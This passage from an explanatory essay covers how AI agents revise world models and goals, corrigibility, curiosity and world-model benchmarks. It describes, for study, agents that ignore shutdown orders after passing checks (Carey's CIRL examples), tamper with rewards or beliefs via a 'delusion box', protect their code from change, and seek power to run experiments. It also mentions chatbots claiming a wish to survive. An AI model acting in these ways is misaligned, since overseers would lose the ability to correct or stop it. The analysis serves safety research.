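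The conditions may also hold approximately. If Λ′ is the first agent's variable and Λ the second's, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Here *H* is the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Λ. The terms on the right measure how far Λ is from full mediation and how far Λ′ is from full redundancy.

In the ferry example, suppose each tide lasts twenty slots, and let the first ten crossings and the last ten be the two parts. Whether the tide is strong is one bit of information, and ten crossings leave only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about it. Any other theory that fully explains why the two parts resemble each other must therefore determine the tide to within 0.006 bits, even if the tide has a different name in that theory. If each tide lasted only two slots, a single crossing would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty,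 and the bound would be 0.94 bits out of 1, which guarantees almost nothing.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas. Any moderately large chunk of the gas is enough to measure the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent might therefore recover its goal after learning quantum mechanics, at least for a gas that has settled to an even temperature.

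However, the theorem requires both models to make the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world, and agents often replace a model because its predictions were wrong. The theorem therefore applies only to concepts drawn from what the old model predicted correctly. It also proves that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it, and some collections of observations have no natural latent.

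The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to many concepts at once. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) illustrates it with three words. A coin toss picks animals or tools as the topic, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". A record that stores each word separately uses two bits per word, so looking up two words takes four bits. Storing the topic once reduces this to three. Condensation favours records that use as few bits as possible for every such lookup.

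*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that two records with perfect scores must agree on each concept, taken together with the broader concepts above it. Wentworth and Lorell's result about two natural latents is a special case. A score is perfect only if each concept can be worked out from any single observation it bears on. This is rare in practice, so Eisenstat also proved a more complicated theorem for imperfect scores. His *Research directions in condensation* asks for less artificial examples and suggests that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points in a scene, may not meet the stronger conditions he has proposed.

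Kirchner tried the scoring method on small language models. On data with concepts planted in it, a common tool for extracting a network's features got 86% of the way to the best possible score. But Kirchner did not test whether two high-scoring records agree, which is the claim that matters for a goal. *Condensation and relevance* points out that both theories assume that agents already agree about a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Even a perfect match between old and new concepts would not settle whether a diamond maximiser should count carbon-14, if its old concept never separated the two kinds of carbon.

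### Whether capable agents will have fixed goals

De Blanc's problem suggests that revising a model can endanger a goal that was safe. An agent may act well for years, learn better physics, and then pursue a damaged version of what its designers wanted. This assumes that the agent had a definite goal separate from its model, and that the goal could stay fixed while the model changed.

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions the assumption that an advanced AI's goal will never change. Critics call an agent with such a goal a "wrapper mind", because the goal is wrapped around all its abilities, which serve it. People are often unsure what is right, and others can change their minds by talking to them, so nostalgebraist asks why an artificial mind could not be similar. One commenter accepts that moral uncertainty will arise by default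 in systems trained on complex rewards, but doubts that people could persuade a system much cleverer than they are. Another notes that an agent that already has a fixed goal will try to protect it from change. That would explain why a fixed goal lasts, but not how the agent came to have one.

In a post, the AI safety company Conjecture uses the ontological crisis to argue that fixed goals are impractical. Its example is a machine programmed to maximise paperclips. If the utility function takes the machine's observations as input, paperclips stop counting whenever the machine can't observe them, and a new camera could break the function. If it takes the machine's internal description of the world as input, a change in the machine's concepts will distort it. The programmers would also have to understand the internal concepts of a future superintelligence before building it. Conjecture concludes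 that real agents will learn their utility functions from examples and that experience will keep changing those functions.

Such an agent might cope better with a change of ontology, because it could relearn its values along with its concepts. People could also correct its values with new data after deployment. But it might draw the wrong lesson from its examples or drift as it learns. Its planner would also tend to find actions that the learned function overrates. Conjecture expects this to limit the damage, because a planner exploiting errors in its own values would act incoherently instead of pursuing some alien aim efficiently. Even so, a powerful incoherent agent could do great harm.

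*AI agents have contextual utility functions* argues that what an agent wants will usually depend on its context, partly because few of the possible utility functions ignore context. With ten possible states, each either good or bad, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 fixed utility functions. If whether each state is good or bad can differ between three contexts, there are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, and fewer than one in a million of these stays the same in every context. But training doesn't pick functions at random, and it may favour simple ones that apply in every context.

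The count also includes goals that are fixed even though what the agent values varies over time. A ferry agent that values speed on weekdays and scenery on Sundays has one stable goal with two parts, and on Monday it can plan for a scenic Sunday. Its goal changes only if on Monday it does not care what happens on Sunday, and on Sunday it drops Monday's plans. Such an agent is harder to predict, according to the essay. It might abandon a dangerous plan halfway, or abandon the restraint that had kept it safe.

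### Reasoning about one's own goal

A 2025 argument predicts that language-model agents that work on long tasks, reason at length and remember some of their conclusions will change goals without learning any new physics. Developers train such an agent to ask what each subtask is for, because it may do the wrong thing if it misunderstands one. If the agent keeps asking, it gets to the user's request, and then to why it follows requests at all. The answer lies in the network's weights, which neither the agent nor its developers can read precisely. An agent trying to do its job well therefore has a reason to work out what its job really is. In doing so, it in effect revises its model of itself, and it may reach a conclusion its developers never intended.

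Such reasoning may also take the agent outside the conditions it was trained in. If it asks how its values would apply to an agent running the world, it is testing them on a case its developers probably never checked.

Critics of the argument point out that thinking about a goal differs from changing it. People can question why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty, and training may have fixed instruction-following at least as deeply in a language model. A defender can answer that hunger strikers stay hungry but act on a goal they adopted by reasoning. Hunger strikes show that chosen goals can override built-in drives in people, but human brains work differently from language models, so we don't know how often the same would happen in a model.

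Training on long tasks also penalises an agent that drops its assigned task. However, the penalty has no effect once the agent stops switching tasks in training, so it may be too weak to counter pressures that appear only later. The same training rewards the agent for carefully reinterpreting instructions, and developers would find it hard to encourage that while discouraging the agent from thinking about its highest goals. They could monitor the agent's written reasoning, if that reasoning continues to reflect how the agent decides.

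The evidence so far is mainly anecdotes, such as long conversations in which a chatbot began to claim that it wanted to survive. These show that a chatbot's stated goals can change, but the chatbots had not been reasoning carefully about their goals and may have been playing a part the user suggested.

### Keeping a wrong model of people

An agent's model includes the people who are supposed to correct it, and an error about them can lead the agent to disregard them. A designer worried about the problems above might prefer an agent whose model never changes, but that agent would keep any such error.

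Suppose the ferry agent loses only 0.5 when a crossing is late. Sailing is then worth +0.25 on average, +0.85 in a weak tide and −0.35 in a strong one. The harbourmaster, who has the same preferences as the agent, orders it to stay in port whenever the tide is strong. In the tideless model every crossing has the same chance of being late, so the agent learns nothing about lateness from the order. It sails anyway and loses an average of 0.35 each time. With further crossings, it becomes more certain that half of all crossings run late, and therefore that it can ignore the harbourmaster. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a person and an AI with the same preferences may still choose differently if their beliefs differ. The paper leaves open how an AI should learn people's preferences while revising what counts as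 a state of the world.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such an agent has a reason to accept being switched off, because the instruction is evidence that switching off is better. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that the agent can lose this reason if its model of the reward contains a mistake.

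In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. By that formula it is worth 2 or 54, both more than the safe action. The person's advice can still teach the agent about θ, but the agent will choose the risky action whatever it believes about θ.

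In 5% of cases, the sign error occurs when θ = 1. Each of these cases yields −50, lowering the average by 2.5. No other case can yield more than 2, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, whatever the person does. An off switch doesn't change this if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent still expects to gain by continuing.

If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and switching off any agent that ignores the advice. This fails if the agent can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down makes sound agents shut down too, so they do no useful work. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it.

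Checking the model first may not help either. Under one proposal, the agent follows the person's instructions for a trial period and acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted those instructions well. Carey imagines an agent that represents a good action and a bad one as a single action. The person always takes the good one. The agent predicts this perfectly, passes the check, and from then on always takes the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will ignore every later instruction to shut down, and its records will show no error. The ferry's predictive checks had the same weakness, since they could not reveal the tide when the log did not distinguish between tides.

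*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold: the agent knows the person's values, it knows everything the person has observed, its decision to shut down takes effect, and the person never requests shutdown when continuing would be better. An agent that does not meet all four might still behave well, but the proof does not guarantee it. The ferry agent does not meet the second condition, because it does not know what the harbourmaster sees when the tide is strong.

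A correct model would not be enough to make every kind of agent accept correction. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed five standards for accepting correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that simply maximise their expected total reward, in environments that include an off switch and a way for the agent to rewrite its own rewards. It proves that no single reward function makes such agents meet all five standards in all these environments.

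Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that overrides the rest of the system. The agent would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even if its rewards, prior or list of possible actions were wrong. Engineers would have to define shutdown in terms of the hardware or the code, because a definition in the agent's own concepts could fail if those concepts were wrong or the agent replaced them.

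## Is an agent that wants knowledge safer or more dangerous?

An agent judges its success through its own observations and beliefs, so it can sometimes gain by making them false. Suppose a ferry agent gets a reward of +1 whenever the port's clock shows that it arrived on time. It can get the same reward for arriving late if it sets the clock back. An agent that wanted to know when it had arrived would gain nothing from a wrong clock. This is the main reason to think that a desire for knowledge would make an agent safer. The reason to think it would make an agent more dangerous is what the agent might do to get that knowledge.

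### Agents that can fake what they see

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Each of the agent's actions includes a small program, and the box runs this program on whatever the world sends before the agent sees it. Like AIXI, the agents have unlimited computing power, and they have explored enough to suspect that the box exists. They differ in what they want:

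- The reward-seeking agent wants a high reward signal, which arrives as part of its observations.
- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly as often as it can.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to have ruled out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant date.

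The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), so the agent will use the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). A ferry agent that sails only in weak tides averages a reward of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would give up ferrying for the box by the time it was 77% sure the box existed.

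The goal-seeking agent can use the box to show itself the shortest series of observations that would count as success. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, each step of delay halves the value of success. If the real goal takes ten steps and the fake takes three, the agent will choose the fake as soon as it thinks the box has more than a 0.8% chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns about a complicated world, so it programs the box to show something simple that it can always predict correctly.

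The knowledge-seeking agent already knows what its own program will show, so the result cannot rule out any more worlds. It may try the box to learn how it works, but after that it has more to learn from the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general AI. However, their arguments are informal, not proofs, and the one about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already plans with a correct model. They only expect similar behavior from the version that has to learn.

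They then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. Because the box already supplies maximum reward, the reward-seeking agent only needs to keep existing, and under some simplifying conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking agent might hide, remove threats or negotiate so that it can use the box safely. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning. It would have a reason to resist people who wanted to change it, even though it has no interest in deceiving itself.

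### Keeping an ordinary goal

A designer who wants punctual ferries may be able to keep the agent from deceiving itself without giving up that goal. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent infers the model that best explains everything it has done and seen, then values outcomes by what that model implies about the state of the world. The model also covers the agent's own actions, so the agent predicts that observations it fakes will give it no new information.

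Hibbard's main example is a world of three on/off variables that follow a fixed cycle, except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly names the third. It can also overwrite both readings. As long as it doesn't overwrite them, it always knows the third variable, which equals the previous value of one of the visible variables. Overwriting them would make its guesses less and less accurate because of the random errors. The agent leaves its readings alone because it would otherwise be right only about 66% of the time after 100 steps, and eventually about half the time.

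The agent keeps observing only because the world is partly random. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would see no further value in observing. The designers must also describe the goal, such as keeping John Smith healthy, before the agent has learned its model, so the agent faces the same ontology identification problem as the diamond maximiser.

According to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent that learns its goal as well as its model could cheat more subtly, by biasing the evidence about its goal so that it learns one that is easier to satisfy. For example, a ferry agent that learns what passengers want might survey only those who don't mind being late.

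*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that calculates the reward, from tampering with the function's inputs. A self-driving car would be tampering with inputs if it used a bug to make its GPS show that it was at the destination and then stopped driving. One of the paper's remedies for input tampering, taken from Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs.

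That remedy raises the possibility of belief tampering, in which the agent changes its beliefs, or the model that produces them, to gain reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can represent the same belief differently. One might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its current model.

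Suppose the ferry's reward function treats the first number in the agent's forecast as the chance of an on-time crossing, and adding the tide to the model would change the order of the numbers. An agent that wants on-time crossings then has a reason to leave the tide out of its model, unless someone will correct the reward function at the same time. So a safeguard against self-deception can discourage an agent from improving its world model.

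Everitt and colleagues describe a second design without this incentive. The agent plans as if it will use its current model to choose all its later actions, so it sees no benefit in protecting or corrupting the model. This requires a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could seek out belief states that the function misinterprets. If designers can meet these conditions, this design offers another protection against the delusion box besides a desire for knowledge.

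### Wanting surprise and wanting to learn

Ring and Orseau took their fourth agent from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, which proposed it as one that needs no teacher to set its tasks. It chooses the actions whose results are hardest to predict. This is a good way to learn in a deterministic world, because every surprise rules out some hypothesis, but when chance is involved, a result can be surprising without being informative. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts such an agent from working out which world it is in.

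Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore defined an agent that seeks information gain, which measures how far an observation *e* moves the agent's probabilities:

$$\text{IG}(e) = \sum_h P(h \mid e)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h)}$$

Before acting, the agent averages its information gain over the results it thinks possible. If a ferry agent begins by treating every lateness rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, it expects to gain about 0.28 bits from its first crossing. After 1,000 crossings, half of them late, it expects to gain about 0.0007 bits from the next one, although the outcome is still as unpredictable as a coin toss. An agent that wanted surprise would therefore keep sailing indefinitely, even after one that wanted information had moved on to investigate something else.

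Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent does not count noise as information, that it learns to predict even the results of actions it never takes, and that it avoids inescapable traps. They focused on an agent whose hypothesis class includes every world a computer could simulate, including worlds that involve chance. With a smaller class, wanting information may not help. The tideless ferry agent, for example, would still expect to learn nothing about lateness from the gauge.

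In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) measured learning by how much an agent can shorten its records. The agent stores everything it observes, keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it, and earns a reward in proportion to the bits it saves. An agent that discovered Newton's law of gravity would earn a large reward, because a short formula greatly compresses the records of many falling objects. In the ferry example, recording which of 1,000 crossings were late takes 1,000 bits if half were late and lateness looks random. An agent that noticed the connection to the gauge could encode the same outcomes in about 469 bits, plus a few to state the rule.

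Both a dark room and a screen of white noise bore this agent, because it can already compress the darkness almost completely and will never learn to compress the noise.

Compression progress comes closer than information gain to the understanding standard, because it can reward a concept that was not on any list. But the agent gets the reward only after it has found the concept. Until then, it has to guess where progress is likely, and Schmidhuber expects it to lose interest in data that seem likely to stay incompressible, given its experience so far. It could easily lose interest in ferry delays this way, because an agent cannot always tell noise from a pattern it has not yet found. Schmidhuber points out that the decimal digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, although a very short program generates them all.

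### Curiosity in trained agents

In 1990, Schmidhuber's first curious systems received a reward whenever their predictions were wrong, on the assumption that large errors would lead to learning. Follow-up work in 1991 rewarded improvements in prediction instead, because a system rewarded for errors would concentrate on whatever was random or too hard for it. But rewarding errors is simpler, and researchers kept returning to it.

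In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, and rewarded them only for prediction error, not for their score. One version still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one novelty to the next, so seeking novelty often raises the score. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

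The agents also received no signal that a game had ended, so they treated death as an event "to be avoided only if it is boring". They did avoid it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Their caution came from the rules of the games and would not carry over to a setting where a fatal accident led to something new.

The noisy-TV problem, a thought experiment, illustrates the main weakness of these agents. If a television changes to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button, the next picture is always a surprise, and an agent rewarded for surprise may never leave. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Without the television, agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television drastically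 slowed the curious agents, although some eventually learned to reach the reward consistently.

Even a perfect model would not fix this, because the channels really are random. Burda and colleagues add that a poor model can cause the same fixation in a world with no randomness, because whatever the model cannot represent looks like noise. The crossings look like noise to the ferry agent whose model leaves out the tide. A reward for surprise would keep it watching them, which wastes time if it never thinks of the tide but gives it more data if it does. A reward for learning might make it stop watching too early.

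Engineers have tried to make curious agents distinguish the two cases. One early method made the agent predict only the features of the world it could affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails if the agent can change the channel. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) removed forecasting. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers. The second network does badly on unfamiliar observations and well on familiar ones, whatever order they come in, so the agent soon loses interest in a television with a few channels. According to *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a television that showed an endless series of new pictures could still trap the agent forever.

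The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim as rewarding only the uncertainty that more data could reduce. OPINE-World, the game-playing system described earlier, did not need to make this distinction because its games contain no randomness.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to correct every mistake that costs it reward. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still achieve:

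$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here *h*<sub><*t*</sub> is everything that has happened before step *t*, *V*<sup>π</sup> is the value of the agent's policy in environment ν, and *V*\* is the value of the best policy from that point on. Past mistakes don't count against the agent, because the standard compares it only with what is still possible. A wrecked ferry that can no longer earn anything counts as doing as well as possible, since no policy could earn more.

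The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven": no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward for ever. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any plan, such as steering towards the rocks for five minutes, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out the plan there only three times and then never again.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth attempt, and pays the maximum reward for ever afterwards.
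3. An agent that never makes the fourth attempt sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves in the same way in both.
4. In the imagined environment, one more attempt would bring the maximum reward, but the agent goes on earning less. Its shortfall there never disappears.
5. The agent is therefore not optimal in every environment. An agent that is optimal in all of them must try the plan infinitely many times.

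If each attempt has a 1% chance of wrecking the ferry, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is 37%, and of surviving 1,000, about 0.004%. The agent will eventually destroy itself with probability 1, unless it loses the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost the opportunity "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer do anything that might destroy it.

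The theorem covers any event that the agent's history would reveal, so it applies to harm to other people too. An agent that keeps having recognisable opportunities to cause a certain disaster will eventually cause it. An agent with the dogmatic prior described earlier can keep a false belief for ever because it never risks testing it. To correct every belief that hurts its performance, an agent therefore has to take every such risk.

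One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would enable him to fly. He never tested this, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Cohen and colleagues think a sensible agent has to live with this kind of uncertainty, and they show that an agent that only maximises expected reward can reach the same conclusion. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent gives each step's reward 90% of the weight of the step before. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Any further attempt is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from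 the first action, so it never tries again.

The theorem sets no deadline, and a designer need not require optimality in every computable environment. The theorem is a bigger problem for a strong form of the understanding standard, which requires an agent to eventually settle every question that matters. It does not affect a weaker form, in which the agent stays open to correction but leaves some questions unanswered.

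The information-seeking agent that Orseau and colleagues defined avoids inescapable traps. This does not contradict the theorem, because that agent does not have to become optimal at earning reward in every environment. It weighs each risk against everything else it could still learn, and it would learn nothing more if it were destroyed. BayesExp and Inq, two agents to which the theorem does apply, explore in a similar way but in bursts of limited length, so what they would lose after a burst ends may not deter them.

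As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, the probability that the mentor chooses the action depends on how much Mentee expects to learn by watching. Mentee begins with a finite amount to learn, so this probability falls to zero in the long run. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. It may do better because it can plan using what it has seen.

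Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average, Mentee earned more points than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

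The mentor's guidance protects Mentee only while it is exploring. When Mentee acts on its own judgement, it can still cause a disaster if it draws the wrong lesson from what it has seen. The mentor must also be someone who would not cause the disaster, and the mentor's habits limit what Mentee can discover. If no captain ever looks at the tide gauge, Mentee may never learn about the tide by exploring under a captain's guidance. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to raising children, where parents try to provide surroundings in which a child might break an arm but not their neck.

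### What a knowledge-seeking agent would spare

An agent that avoids traps protects its own ability to learn. If a plan destroyed the harbour and everyone in it but left the agent's instruments working, the plan would not be a trap in this sense. The agent might learn more from it than from another year of crossings.

Omohundro's argument about resources also applies to an agent that wants knowledge. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a machine that takes apart roads, buildings and human bodies to build larger circuits, so that it can play chess as well as possible. A machine that wanted to understand the universe would have at least as many uses for the material, since it could also build telescopes and laboratories.

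One common motive for seizing power would be weaker in an agent that wants knowledge. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) warn in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain unlimited power to control how it receives its reward. A knowledge-seeking agent cannot satisfy itself with faked data, so it has less reason to take over its own inputs. It would still want enough power to run its experiments and to prevent people from stopping them.

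Even an agent that wants to learn people's preferences can be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues point out that it might forcefully interrogate its users.

An agent that begins with a finite amount to learn, as Mentee does, can expect to learn less and less from further experiments. But if it wants only knowledge, even a tiny expected gain will decide what it does, because it has nothing to weigh against that gain. An agent that also valued punctual crossings or human lives could stop once the remaining gains were too small to justify a delay or a risk to life. This is a reason to make curiosity one of an agent's several aims, as Burda and colleagues did in the maze, rather than its only one.

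### Curiosity as a safety plan

Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety plan when he introduced xAI in July 2023. He said the company's goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, and he argued that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side because humanity is much more interesting than its absence.

The delusion box supports part of this plan, because an AI that wants to understand the universe has less reason to deceive itself than one that wants a high reward. But Musk's argument also depends on the AI looking after people because it finds them interesting.

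Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected to this the same month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*. He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI might find people more interesting than moons and still not want them to be free, happy or numerous. He also argued that nobody yet knew how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal, so the plan could fail even if curiosity were a good goal.

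Suppose an AI wants to know what share of people have a certain yes-or-no trait, and starts by treating every share as equally likely. Studying a million people would give it about 9.4 bits of information, and studying eight billion would give it about 15.8. The first million would provide 59% of the information, so the AI could learn most of what it wanted from a tiny fraction of humanity. Real people differ in far more than one trait, so they would stay informative for longer, but each additional person would still tend to teach the AI less than the one before.

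Musk's argument works only if humanity, living much as it does now, is more interesting than anything else a powerful AI could bring about. Musk could point out that people keep producing new science and art and so would never become predictable, which would make humanity more interesting than an empty planet. But the AI would have other options, such as putting people in extreme situations to see how they react or replacing them with creatures of its own design. In Schmidhuber's terms, the agent would also lose interest in whatever it had already learned to compress, however beautiful it was.

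The experiments with noisy televisions illustrate Alexander's other objection. Engineers meant to build agents that explored, but the agents also got the reward for changing channels. A more capable system could find stranger ways to satisfy whatever measure of curiosity its designers chose.

By 2025, xAI was promoting its Grok chatbots as "maximally truth-seeking". For a chatbot, this mostly means giving accurate answers even when they are unwelcome, which is different from wanting to learn. A system can answer accurately without wanting to find anything out, as LawZero intends its Scientist AI to do, and a system that wants knowledge might lie to get it. The results about knowledge-seeking agents therefore have little bearing on xAI's claim, which people can test more directly by checking Grok's answers. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own opinions before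 answering controversial questions. The company explained that the model had been trying to match its maker's views, and changed the model's instructions.

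## Whether present AI systems revise their models

A system can do well at a task without a sound model of its surroundings, and it can have a sound model that it never revises. Researchers tell these cases apart by changing something after the system has learned, or by showing it evidence that contradicts its model, and then watching what it does. AI systems improved so quickly in 2026 that some of the results are already out of date.

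### A street map under stress

The Manhattan study mentioned at the start became a well-known example of good performance without a sound model. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models from scratch on taxi rides written as lists of turns. Given an origin, a destination and the turns so far, a model had to predict the next turn. The researchers then added detours by replacing the model's move with another legal one, with a fixed probability at each turn. Every street stayed open, although Quanta Magazine described this as blocking 1% of the streets.

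A model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips when there were no detours, 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, and only 8% when that chance was 10%. With a 1% chance at each turn, about one in three forty-turn trips has at least one detour, so a fall of 30 points is roughly what one would expect if a single detour usually made the model fail a trip of that length.

A model trained on random walks handled detours far better. It completed 99% of its trips when the chance of a detour was 1%, and 74% when it was 75%. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the model's moves, it looked little like Manhattan, and they concluded that the model had not learned the true map.

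Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also changed the activity to represent an intersection next to the destination, then checked whether the model's next move would reach the destination from there. It did at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, so the model was using its map as well as storing it.

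According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model failed because it lost track of its position on the map. It stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, and if the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active. This happened mainly on unusually long trips. The test destinations were typically 32 moves away, whereas training rides began 9 moves from their goal. The model still made an illegal move on only 8.5% of these trips, and strengthening the signal for its true position prevented many of the errors. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that networks with more layers did substantially better on the Manhattan task.

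The Manhattan study is therefore weaker evidence of a missing map than it first appeared. However, Beckmann and colleagues' main analysis does not cover the shortest-route model, which a single detour could ruin. Neither study tested revision. The networks learned nothing after training, so if a street had closed permanently, they could not have retained that information from one ride to the next.

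### Exploring without a reward

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested whether systems learn a usable model when nobody rewards them for exploring. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles. Seventeen of the worlds involve chance. A player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal, and can reset it at any time. It then does one of three tasks:

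- choose the missing part of a partly hidden final frame from six options;
- report when one of the world's rules changes;
- bring part of the grid into a target arrangement.

Each task is set in every world, which makes 129 problems. In the second task, the player's model used to be right but stops fitting, as the ferry agent's does when its harbourmaster goes on leave.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five reasoning models from mid-2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than the models in every world and on every type of task. However, the comparison favors people, because the human score on each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 people's results, while each model had one attempt. On a pass-or-fail problem, five successes out of 20 were enough for a full human score.

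People and models also explored differently. People used about an eighth of their actions to reset and another eighth to wait and see what happened. No model used more than 7% of its actions for the two combined, and Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter might rerun a trial. Warrier and colleagues suspect that this is why people learned more, but they did not test it, for example by removing the reset.

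The models' written reasoning suggests a second weakness. Sometimes a model detected that its observations contradicted the rules it had learned, but still used those rules for its prediction. This finding is less secure than the scores because it comes from reading examples of the reasoning.

### Being told that a model is wrong

*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test in which agents can ask directly whether their model is right. An agent has to work out the rules of a hidden deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of letters one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The machine accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it finishes in. The agent can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, or propose a complete machine and ask whether it is the hidden one.

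Suppose the hidden machine accepts a string if the number of *a*'s in it is a multiple of three. The agent finds that the machine accepts the empty string but rejects "a" and "aa". It proposes a two-state machine that rejects every string containing an *a*, and learns that this is wrong. If the agent then tries "aaa", which the hidden machine accepts, it has to add a third state to its model.

The number of possible machines grows quickly with size. With two letters and *n* states, there are

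$$n^{2n} \times 2^n$$

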